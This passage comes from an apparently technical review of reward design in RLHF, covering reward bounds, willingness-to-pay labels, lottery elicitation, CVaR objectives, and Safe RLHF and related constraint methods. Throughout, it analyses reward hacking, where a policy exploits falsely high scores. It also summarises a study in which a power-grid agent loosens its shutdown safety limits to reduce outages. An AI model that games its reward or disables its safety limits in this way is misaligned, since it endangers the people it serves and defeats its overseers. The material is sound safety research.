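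These experiments show that the penalty can help when extreme rewards exist, but they don't show that ordinary reward models produce such rewards. Zhang and colleagues say that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The experiments also used GRPO, a training algorithm that in its usual form limits how much one extreme reward can count.

The penalty also makes rare excellent answers harder to learn. Suppose a starting model produces a breakthrough once in a million attempts, and training could raise that to once in a hundred. The KL divergence would be 0.08 nats, but the Rényi divergence at $\alpha = 2$ would be 4.6 nats, the same as for the useless policy in the worked example. The forum post suggests a simpler rule that limits how many times more common any answer can become, but it has the same drawback. With a limit of 100, the trained model could produce the breakthrough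 at most once in 10,000 attempts.

### Bounded rewards hide the stakes again

The other solution in the forum post is to keep the reward within fixed limits. If no score can exceed 5, an answer that appears once in 100,000 times can add hardly anything to the average.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that bounding rewards can make a large difference. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with several kinds of reward and compared its answers with the starting model's, adjusting for length. The model won 0.1% of comparisons when trained on unbounded scores and 70.8% when trained with their own bounded reward. But it won none when they limited rewards by clipping them to within one standard deviation of a running average, possibly because the limits could rise with the scores.

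One method replaces an answer's score $r$ with $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability of beating the reference answer, so the reward becomes a win rate again. An answer 10 points below the reference gets about 0.00005, and one 20 points below gets almost exactly 0. Even if the original scores had correctly shown that the second answer was far worse, the new reward would barely distinguish them.

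Bounded rewards are also common where software can measure success. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding raw speedups led to problems with outliers and favoured easy tasks. It used four rewards instead: −1 for a wrong program and 1, 2 or 3 for a correct one, depending on which standard versions it beat by more than 5%. The new rewards worked better, and the final model's programs ran on average 2.1 times as fast as a standard optimiser's. But a program 6% faster than both standard versions received the same 3 points as one 100 times faster.

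*AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives larger rewards for larger speedups, up to a cap at four times the original speed. Changing the cap had little effect because most speedups during training were well below it. A cap does little harm in such cases, but it removes the extra reward for an exceptionally fast program.

If the stakes really are heavy-tailed, cutting off the extremes introduces a new error into the reward. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no reason to prefer a huge gain to a large one, or a large loss to a huge one.

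*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent can cause a catastrophe by pursuing a fixed but imperfect goal, even if true rewards always lie between −1 and 1. The paper describes an agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, which reduces the number of outages but risks a catastrophic blackout.

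### A ceiling without a floor

Catastrophic Goodhart comes from falsely high scores, so a developer could limit high scores and leave low ones alone. The three policies from the earlier comparison show the effect of this limit, if the developer knows the true utilities. A always gives 1, B usually gives 2 but gives −1,000 in 1% of cases, and C usually gives 0 but gives 1,000 in 1% of cases.

| Policy | True average | Limited to between −5 and 5 | Limited only above, at 5 |
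|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −8.02 | 1.93 | −8.02 |
| C | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With both a floor and a ceiling on the reward, B looks best, although it is the worst. A ceiling alone correctly ranks B last, but it also wrongly ranks A above C.

Falsely low scores are less dangerous than falsely high ones because optimisation steers the policy away from them. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the starting model's answers scores −1,000,000. Dropping those answers raises the average reward by 10, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.00001 nats. If the scores were mistaken, users lose only a few good answers. An agent may lose more, because it can't always avoid a bad result without also avoiding the action that led to it. One false score of −1,000,000 in every 100,000 runs could train it to stop using a useful tool altogether.

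Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a smooth version of a one-sided limit:

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The new reward is about −10 and −20 for answers 10 and 20 points below the reference, and −0.007 and −0.00005 for answers 5 and 10 points above it. For helpfulness, the reference is set so that about 85% of the starting model's answers score below it. Wang and colleagues argue that once an answer is good, further gains in score matter little and are often unreliable. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, ordinary RLHF with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about 10, compared with only 1.01 under the new reward.

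The method also makes it harder for a high score in one area to offset a low score in another. Suppose one answer beats the helpfulness reference 90% of the time and the harmlessness reference 90% of the time, while another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. The two answers tie when their original scores are added, but adding the transformed scores makes the first 1.8 times as likely as the second, if the starting model gives both equally often. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way were better at being both helpful and harmless at every KL penalty strength tested.

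Later results are less favourable. In tests by Fu and colleagues, a model trained with this reward won 47.6% of comparisons with the starting model, far better than with unbounded scores but well below the 70.8% for the version with limits on both sides. They argue that very large rewards of either sign make training unstable, because RLHF often uses a second network to predict future reward and extreme values are hard to predict. *LongR* (2026), which trains models to reason about long texts, started with a reward that had a ceiling of 1 but no floor. Adding a floor of −1 raised its overall test score from 36.23 to 36.98. The gain is small, and neither experiment measured rare disasters, which are the reason to leave out the floor.

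A reward that falls steeply at the low end is also only as informative as the scores it is computed from. If those scores come from pairwise comparisons, removing the reward's floor doesn't reveal how severe the bad outcomes were, because the judges never recorded that.

The ceiling's main drawback is that it can undercount rare excellent results. C scores higher than A only if the ceiling is above 100, and a ceiling of 1,000 would count C's successes in full. But with the $1/x^2$ distribution from the worked example, a ceiling of 1,000 would still let a policy gain about 10 points from false high scores with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. That is more than 500 times the divergence needed without a ceiling, but it is still small.

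*CUDA-L1* shows how a low limit on rewards can hide exceptional results. Its 250 final programs had a median speedup of 1.42 times and a mean of 3.12. The fastest ran 120 times as fast as the original and accounts for about 15% of that mean. During training, the researchers limited unusually high rewards, "whether legitimate or not", so that no single solution would dominate.

If a program appeared more than three times as fast as the original, they also ran it again on another chip and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. A developer who can check results this way could set a much higher ceiling. A quick repeat measurement can't check a research proposal whose value may take years to establish.

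## Asking people how much better an answer is

Any limit on rewards is easier to set well if the developer knows what each outcome is worth, and the most direct way to find out is to ask people. Whitfill and Slocum argue that asking is necessary. They prove that no algorithm can always pick the best available model if its only data are comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

### Trading one prompt against another

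The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to the first prompt, and the second model gives the better answer to the second. One developer values the improvements on the first and second prompts at 10 and 1, and should choose the first model. Another values them at 1 and 10, and should choose the second. But both agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they label every comparison identically. An algorithm that receives only the labels must give both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

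The theorem concerns one developer's preferences at a time, so the problem remains even if all judges agree. It assumes that these preferences between models meet the consistency conditions of expected utility. A model's value is then a sum over prompts:

$$U(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y\mid x)\,u(x,y)$$

Multiplying every utility on one prompt by 10 can change which model is best, but it doesn't change any comparison between answers to that prompt.

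One of the conditions, continuity, implies that the developer would accept a small enough chance of any catastrophe in exchange for an ordinary improvement. Someone who believes an event must not happen even once, as in Christiano's definition of a catastrophe, would not accept that trade, so no finite utility can describe their preferences.

The theorem also depends on limits to what a model can do. If one model could give the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to identify it. To show that real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. This is suggestive evidence at best, because wrong labels or poor generalisation could also raise the loss on some prompts, and a higher loss doesn't prove that the model's answers got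 worse.

Collecting more votes on each pair wouldn't solve the problem. Xing showed that we can't use votes to separate the value of a difference from the attention judges give it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) points out a similar limit when judgements are noisier on some prompts than on others.

### Putting a price on an improvement

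Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to measure willingness to pay, a concept from economics. A judge sees a prompt and two answers, marks the better one, and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the other.

The developer then fits scores so that the differences between them match the prices. If $m_i$ is the price for pair $i$, the reward model minimises

$$\sum_{i}\Big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i}) - m_i\Big)^2$$

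The best prediction under squared error is the average price, which is what an expected value requires. Finally, the developer trains the policy to maximise the average score. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data this method always finds the best available model, as long as the prices are accurate and a dollar is worth the same however much the judge has already spent.

They also adapted DPO to use prices. The new loss resembles that of IPO, which sets the same target for every pair, but here each pair has its own target:

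$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - m\right)^2$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, the training target is for the policy to multiply the odds in the winner's favour by about 2.7 if the price is 0.1, and by about 22,000 if the price is 1.

Five judges put a price on how much better one answer was than the other in more than 25,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The judges estimated that naming a price took 6–10% more time than only choosing the better answer. One pair with a high value (6.34) contained a full answer about data structures and a spreadsheet error message, while a pair with a low value (0.13) contained two accurate descriptions of the nuclear family.

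A model trained on prices predicted the judges' prices for new pairs with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained on wins and losses. The prices therefore contain information missing from the choices alone. But the size of the gap is unsurprising, because only the first model was trained to predict prices, and the test can't show whether those prices were right.

### Whether prices produced better models

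The most direct test of the theorem used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that judges could say which model they preferred as a whole. Over 401 trials, the method that used prices picked the model judges preferred 90% of the time, and DPO did so 83% of the time. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the price method was correct 92% of the time and DPO 33%, with ties counting as correct for both. These results are good evidence that people's prices match their own overall judgements, at least for ordinary answers.

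In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the exact difference in value for each pair. Training on those differences led to 50% more average reward than DPO, and the advantage was largest on pairs with large differences. Real judges are much noisier, so the 50% gain shows what training on exact differences could achieve.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the prices people gave. The first five rows below show how often each trained model favoured the better answer.

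| Measure | DPO | Training on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices made the model better on important pairs and worse on style, as its designers intended. But both models were close to chance on the full set, and the gains were reported without a test of statistical significance. The gains also varied with the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the price-weighted figure rose from 47.2% under DPO to 75.6%, while at 0.25 it rose only from 22.8% to 28.2%.

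### Whether people can price a catastrophe

After Whitfill and Slocum divided each judge's prices by their standard deviation, the prices had thin tails, with extreme values even rarer than the Bradley–Terry model implies. Perhaps ordinary conversations contain few disasters, or perhaps people won't name a price a million times higher than usual. The data don't show which explanation is right, so they provide little evidence about how people would price a catastrophe.

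People may not be good at judging how much better an answer is. A judge with $2,000 in savings might pay $1 for better wording and all $2,000 to avoid a fatal dose, but the ratio of 2,000 reflects the judge's savings. The judges in this study paid nothing. Whitfill and Slocum point to findings in economics that real and hypothetical payments are broadly similar, but ability to pay limits both.

Dividing each judge's prices by their standard deviation also caps how much one price can count, as it does in GRPO. If a judge prices one catastrophe and 4,999 ordinary pairs, whose prices vary by about $1, the catastrophe is scored at about 71 standard deviations whether its price is $1,000 or $1,000,000. The $1,000,000 price also shrinks the judge's ordinary prices almost to nothing compared with those of other judges. The division limits the influence of judges who exaggerate, but it also penalises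 a judge who happened to receive more of the serious cases.

Squared error is also sensitive to typing mistakes. If 1,000 similar improvements are each worth $5 and a judge types $5,000 for one of them, the average price doubles. A median would ignore the mistake, but it would also ignore any real loss that rare.

A developer could instead ask judges how much they would pay to remove a small risk. A judge who would pay $10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event implicitly values avoiding it at $1,000,000, even if the judge doesn't have that much money.

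### Choices between lotteries

The judge can also weigh a small risk against an ordinary benefit instead of money. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying such choices between lotteries in future work. For policies A and B, the judge might choose between an agent that always makes a backup and one that finishes a minute sooner but loses a customer's records once in $N$ updates.

Let the result with a backup have utility 1, the quick result utility 2, and the loss of the records an unknown utility $D$. If the judge is indifferent when the risk is $p$, then

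$$1 = 2(1-p) + pD, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = 2 - \frac{1}{p}$$

A judge who is indifferent at a risk of 1 in 1,002 therefore gives the loss a utility of −1,000. The developer can find this risk level by giving the judge a series of ordinary choices.

| Risk of losing the records | Judge's choice | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Backup | D is below −8 |
| 1 in 100 | Backup | D is below −98 |
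| 1 in 1,000 | Backup | D is below −998 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Shortcut | D is above −9,998 |
| 1 in 3,000 | Shortcut | D is above −2,998 |
| 1 in 1,500 | Shortcut | D is above −1,498 |
| 1 in 1,050 | Shortcut | D is above −1,048 |

Seven one-bit answers narrow the utility to between −1,048 and −998. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024) uses a similar procedure, choosing the odds so that each answer halves the range of possible utilities. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem covers only comparisons between answers to one prompt, so it doesn't rule this out. A lottery can combine outcomes from different prompts, so it can show how much one matters relative to another.

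The method can work even if judges make mistakes. Suppose they follow the Bradley–Terry model, preferring a guaranteed 2 to a guaranteed 1 about 73% of the time. In a direct comparison, they would reject the loss of the records every time, which reveals almost nothing about its size. But a 1 in 360 risk of losing the records reduces the expected loss from 1,002 to about 2.8, and judges would choose the shortcut about 14% of the time. Around 100 such choices would be enough to estimate the loss with a standard error of about 10%.

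This calculation assumes that judges understand small probabilities, which is doubtful. If they react to a risk of 1 in 360 as though it were 1 in 36, the estimate is about −10,000, and asking more people who make the same mistake won't correct it. The most informative choices are also probably the hardest to make. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that recovering someone's preferences exactly requires choices between options they value almost equally.

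Wording can also affect people's answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recall in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* the finding that people choose differently when they hear "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality rate". A developer could ask each question in both forms and treat a large difference between the answers as a warning.

### Grades instead of amounts

Many datasets already record roughly how much better one answer is, because judges marked it as slightly or significantly better than the other. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) models a judge as reporting a strong preference whenever the difference in utility between the two answers exceeds a fixed threshold.

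Grades can be enough when the stakes are moderate. In the college example, mentioning the grant makes the answer 1 unit worse for 80% of users and 50 units better for the other 20%. If "slight" means less than 2 and "large" means more than 10, the grades show that the average effect is at least 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = +0.4, so the assistant should mention the grant. If the answer instead helped only 1% of users but was worth 1,000 to each of them, the true average would be about +9. The grades would establish only that it is above −1.9, because the top grade covers every benefit over 10, however large.

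Developers usually turn grades into numbers by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Llama 2's developers tried requiring a score gap larger by 3 for "significantly better" and by 1 for "slightly better". HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, came with a method that multiplies the loss by up to 3. A third method treats the strongest grade as a 95% chance of winning and the weakest as a 65% chance, which correspond to score gaps of 2.9 and 0.6. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes weights of 1, 3 and 10. In all of these methods, a fatal dose can count for no more than any other fault that leads to the strongest grade, such as a spreadsheet error message.

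Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data, which removes some arbitrary choices. Their reward models predicted the judge's grade to within one level about 85% of the time. But the scores still level off. If the boundary of the top grade is at a score gap of 4, a gap of 10 gets that grade 99.8% of the time and a gap of 20 gets it nearly 100% of the time, so the grades barely distinguish the two.

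Grades may still improve ordinary answers. Khorasani and colleagues added them to DPO, and their 8-billion-parameter model beat one trained with DPO in 68% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 65% on another, as judged by a reward model. Their method also corrected for length and estimated the noise on each prompt, so the improvement can't all be credited to the grades.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether knowing the strength of a preference helps. Its method sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest, then trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. In theory, a complete ranking of differences determines every utility apart from the choice of zero and unit. On a dataset from 227 crowdworkers, using the judges' own labels of "slight" or "clear" raised the score on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points, which could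 be chance, and using response times did not help. Using the agreement among four judges raised the score by 3.0 points, but agreement shows how obvious a difference is rather than how much it matters.

### Asking which difference is larger

*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced distinguishability queries, in which a judge looks at two pairs of options, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and picks the better option in that pair only. The idea resembles what *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) calls psychometric utility, where a comparison is easier when the difference in utility is larger. Feng and colleagues report the most promising results in classical control tasks, where the visible difference between two movements may track the difference in their value fairly well. But in written answers, a trivial error can be far easier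 to spot than a dangerous one.

A developer could instead ask a judge which of two differences matters more. Starting from results worth 2 and 1, the judge could look for a third result as far below 1 as 1 is below 2, which makes it worth 0. The next result should be as far below 0 as 0 is below 2, so it is worth −2, and the one after that is worth −6. The distance from the first result doubles each time, so ten doublings cover a loss of 1,024. As with chains of ordinary comparisons, someone has to find suitable outcomes in between. But these steps measure how much each difference matters to the judge, so ten small faults would count as much as a disaster only if the judge thought that together they were as bad.

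### Combining ratings with comparisons

Ratings of single answers are quicker to give than comparisons, but they often fail to separate the best answers, which all get the top score. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons in a model called SCoRa. The model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score it learns from the data, which puts both on the same scale.

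In simulations with 100 items and heavy-tailed scores, SCoRa first used ratings to find the likely best items and then compared those with one another. Each comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. With the largest budget, the correlation between estimated and true scores was about 0.6 with ratings or comparisons alone and over 0.9 with both. Any split that gave each at least a tenth of the budget worked about equally well. When the scores followed a bell curve and SCoRa chose its comparisons at random, using both did not help.

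This result is encouraging for finding rare excellent answers, but it provides little evidence about disasters. The correlation weights each item by $e^{\text{score}}$, so an item scoring 10 points higher counts about 22,000 times as much. The simulation also let judges rate one item as often as needed, which real people would rarely do.

### How far to trust the numbers

One objection to ratings is that judges can be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found a judge who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another judge rated the harm of a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 in one wording and 0 in another. These are extreme cases, but 17% of ratings for equivalent pairs of harmful prompts differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale.

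Such errors don't necessarily average out. Less consistent judges also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent judges reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

Ratings can also contradict choices. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for the same answers and found that the two disagreed in 58% of comparisons. People tended to give higher ratings to answers packed with information but to choose the more accurate answer when comparing two side by side. Most disagreements involved answers of similar quality, and different people supplied the ratings and the choices, so the figure overstates how often one person would contradict themselves.

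Bansal and colleagues also found that which method looks better depends on how success is measured. They used reward models to select answers, one trained on comparisons and one on ratings. When people compared answers, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the model trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people rated answers instead, the gains were 4 points for the comparison model and 5 for the ratings model. A developer who uses only win rate to test a model trained on magnitudes may therefore underestimate it.

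Other evidence is more favourable to asking for numbers. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports studies in which people taught robots by comparing movements. Users found it slightly easier to choose a winner or "about equal" than to mark their preference on a slider, but the slider generally taught the robot better. Willingness to pay also avoids one weakness of ratings, because the judge sees both answers and prices only the difference. On a small shared set of pairs, Whitfill and Slocum's judges agreed about 67% of the time, not far below the 73% for InstructGPT's contractors.

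Magnitudes don't have to be precise to be useful. With a 1% chance of losing the records, a judge who values the loss at −100 instead of −1,000 still ranks policy A above policy B. But valuing the loss at −50 would rank B higher, so errors as large as the one about the reactor could still reverse the decision.

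## Training objectives that weigh the worst outcomes

A developer who has assigned numbers to outcomes still has to decide how to combine them. The ordinary average weights a disaster by its frequency. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of results. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the CVaR of 100 results is the average of the five lowest.

Policy B gives 2 in 99% of cases and −1,000 in the other 1%. Its worst 5% of results consist of that 1% and another 4% in which it gives 2, so its CVaR at $\alpha$ = 5% is (0.01 × −1,000 + 0.04 × 2) / 0.05 = −198.4. Policy A always gives 1, so its CVaR is 1 for every $\alpha$. Policy C gives 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise 0, so its CVaR is 0 for every $\alpha$ up to 99%. CVaR can therefore give more weight to rare disasters, but rare successes don't affect it unless $\alpha$ is close to 100%, and at 100% it equals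 the ordinary average.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent definition that is easier to optimise:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-Z,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $Z$ is the result and $\eta$ is a threshold. The expectation is the average shortfall below the threshold, with results above it counting as zero. For B, the best threshold is 2 and the average shortfall is 0.01 × 1,002 = 10.02. Multiplying this shortfall by 20 and subtracting the product from 2 gives −198.4 again.

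### How a training step changes

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes answers that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. Under CVaR, all results above the threshold count the same, and each shortfall below it is multiplied by $1/\alpha$.

Suppose a batch contains 100 runs of B, one of which fails. In ordinary training, each good run scores 10.02 above the batch average and the failure scores 991.98 below it. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the threshold is 2, so the good runs contribute nothing and the failure's shortfall of 1,002 is multiplied by 20. About 37% of batches of this size contain no failure, and in those the risk affects neither objective.

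Liu and colleagues train a small network to predict the threshold. Each result above the threshold raises it by one unit, and each result below lowers it by $1/\alpha - 1$ units, which is 19 when $\alpha$ is 5%. These changes balance when 5% of results lie below the threshold.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) describes an earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, which scores a batch of answers and trains only on the lowest-scoring ones. If it did this from the start, the model might see only failures and never learn what a good answer looks like. The method therefore starts with a model that has already learned from good examples, uses whole batches at first, and gradually reduces the share it trains on.

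Chaudhary and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small language model, which had to finish film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, the average sentiment score was −2.47 after training on good examples, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse RLHF. The risk-averse method also beat ordinary RLHF on two tasks about avoiding toxic text. With the larger GPT-J, it raised the sentiment score from −1.51 to −1.11, although this was a single run.

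The gain came with a small rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a sample of real text. Perplexity was 44.3 with RLHF and 47.4 with the risk-averse version. Reducing $\alpha$ from 40% to 20% raised both the average reward and the perplexity.

The worst cases in these tests were difficult prompts, which a developer can identify in advance. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about failures that occur once in thousands of attempts at an ordinary prompt.

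### If the reward model understates the disaster

CVaR changes how much weight the worst scores get, but it can't correct the scores themselves. If a reward model learned from comparisons gives B's disaster a score of −5 instead of its true utility of −1,000, CVaR still uses the −5.

| Measure | A | B, disaster scored −5 | B, disaster at its true −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1.93 | −8.02 |
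| CVaR, worst 20% | 1 | 1.65 | −48.1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 0.6 | −198.4 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | −5 | −1,000 |

With the true utility, A wins on every measure, including the ordinary average. With the understated score, A wins only if $\alpha$ is below 7%. A developer can't tell from the comparisons which value to use, and would pick the right policy at 5% but the wrong one at 20%.

A small $\alpha$ can also fail, because B's CVaR never drops below −5. If the only safe alternative always scored −6, it would be better on average than B, whose true average is −8.02, but no choice of $\alpha$ would select it. If the reward model wrongly scores the disaster 1.5, B beats A at every $\alpha$.

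The same correction can penalize harmless faults. Suppose another policy's answers all have a utility of 2, except that 1% contain a misspelling that lowers their utility by 0.01. If judges reject misspellings as consistently as disasters, the reward model may score those answers −5 too. This policy's CVaR over the worst 5% is then 0.6, so A scores higher, although A is only half as useful.

CVaR can be too cautious even with perfect scores. If B's bad result were −50, B would average 1.48, which is better than A's average, but its CVaR over the worst 5% would be −8.4. A company that runs thousands of independent tasks and can absorb the losses would do better with B, though one that could not survive a single such loss might reasonably choose A.

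A risk-averse training objective is most useful when the scores rank outcomes correctly but understate how bad the worst ones are, and the developer has some idea by how much. If an answer that recommends a fatal dose gets the same score as one with a misspelling, the developer needs better data to distinguish them, such as prices or choices between lotteries.

The effect also depends on which results the developer pools. Chaudhary and colleagues select the lowest-scoring answers from a batch that covers many prompts. Liu and colleagues use an objective that takes the worst fraction for each prompt separately, then averages over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 always leads to a result of −5 and the others always lead to 2. Pooling all the results gives a CVaR of 0.6 over the worst 5%. Calculating CVaR for each prompt and then averaging gives 1.93, the same as the ordinary average, so the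 risk aversion has no effect.

### Limits on average harm

Another approach limits harm separately rather than making it part of the reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked judges to compare answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores.

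Judges also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. Training pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, so this scale has a meaningful zero, unlike ordinary Bradley–Terry scores. But the label is binary, so it doesn't distinguish an insult from instructions for making a poison.

The original goal was to maximise average reward while keeping the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

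$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the cost, and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. In practice, training maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. It raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers $\lambda$ once the average cost falls below it.

The researchers put Alpaca-7B through three rounds of this training, and after the first round they added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human judges, and the answers became more helpful. Seven versions with a fixed $\lambda$, from 0.01 to 100, did not balance helpfulness and safety as well. Asking about helpfulness and harm separately also raised agreement between judges, from about 62% for a single overall preference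 to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety.

These are large reductions in common harms, but Chaudhary and colleagues object that a limit on average cost can still allow a rare one. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and the hundredth has a cost of 90, the average is −0.09, which meets a limit of zero. Part of the problem is again that the feedback doesn't record how bad the harmful answer is. A cost of 1,000 for that answer would raise the average to 9.01 and break the limit.

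Later methods change parts of this design. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each answer separately, so that a very harmless answer can't make up for a harmful one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model probably meets the limit, which makes the average more trustworthy but no more sensitive to rare harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against harm while the model generates its answer.

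### Limits on the whole distribution of harm

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison of two whole cost distributions. The new policy's costs must be stochastically smaller than the starting model's, meaning no higher at any percentile. For example, the new policy's 99th-percentile cost, the level that 99% of its answers stay below, must be no higher than the starting model's.

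Few policies meet such a strict condition exactly, so the method, called RAD, requires a minimum total improvement instead:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q),\,0\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

$Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_{\pi}(q)$ are the costs of the starting model and the new policy at percentile $q$, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The weights $w(q)$ set how much each percentile counts. Equal weights give the average cost, and putting all the weight on the highest costs gives CVaR.

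The formula counts improvements but not deteriorations. Suppose every answer from the starting model has a cost of 0. A new policy lowers the cost by 11 in 99% of cases and raises it by 10,000 in the other 1%. With equal weights, its improvement is 10.89, which meets a requirement of at least 10 even though the average cost rises by 89. Putting all the weight on the worst 5% doesn't fix this, because a policy that lowers the cost by 13 instead of 11 in the common cases would meet the requirement.

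Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure falls by the weighted improvements minus the weighted deteriorations, so it falls by at least $\kappa$ if no percentile with nonzero weight gets worse. They say these deteriorations typically shrink towards zero as training converges, but the requirement alone doesn't ensure that they do.

They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights and compared the results with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models throughout. The cost model classified 97% of answers from the CVaR version as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. The version with equal weights reached 92%, so considering the whole distribution helped only when the weights emphasised high costs.

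The CVaR version reduced the highest costs but had a slightly higher average cost than Safe RLHF. It was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, as measured by the reward model. Four of the other versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

The researchers then tested the models on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with GPT-4o-mini as an independent judge. The CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%. Each figure varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs, so this difference could be due to chance. A version whose weights rise exponentially towards the highest costs had a clearer advantage. It was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.0% of prompts and more harmful on 19.9%.

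The cost model in these experiments learned from pairwise comparisons. RAD can make answers with high harm scores less frequent, but it cannot distinguish an insult from advice to take a fatal dose if the cost model gives both the same score.

### Choosing how cautious to be

A single value of $\alpha$ is unlikely to suit both medical advice and creative writing. Training a separate model for every level of caution is expensive, so Liu and colleagues train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input. During training, each prompt comes with one of five values between 10% and 90%, and the model learns to maximise the corresponding CVaR. A developer can then set $\alpha$ to a value between those five without retraining.

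The method stores five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. A small network blends these adjustments according to $\alpha$. For the 70-million-parameter model in the main experiments, this added about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

The table compares methods on safety prompts, using values of $\alpha$ that the new model had not seen in training. The scores are CVaR figures from a cost model with the sign reversed, so higher is safer.

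| Method | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Untrained model, told how cautious to be | 0.98 | 1.63 |
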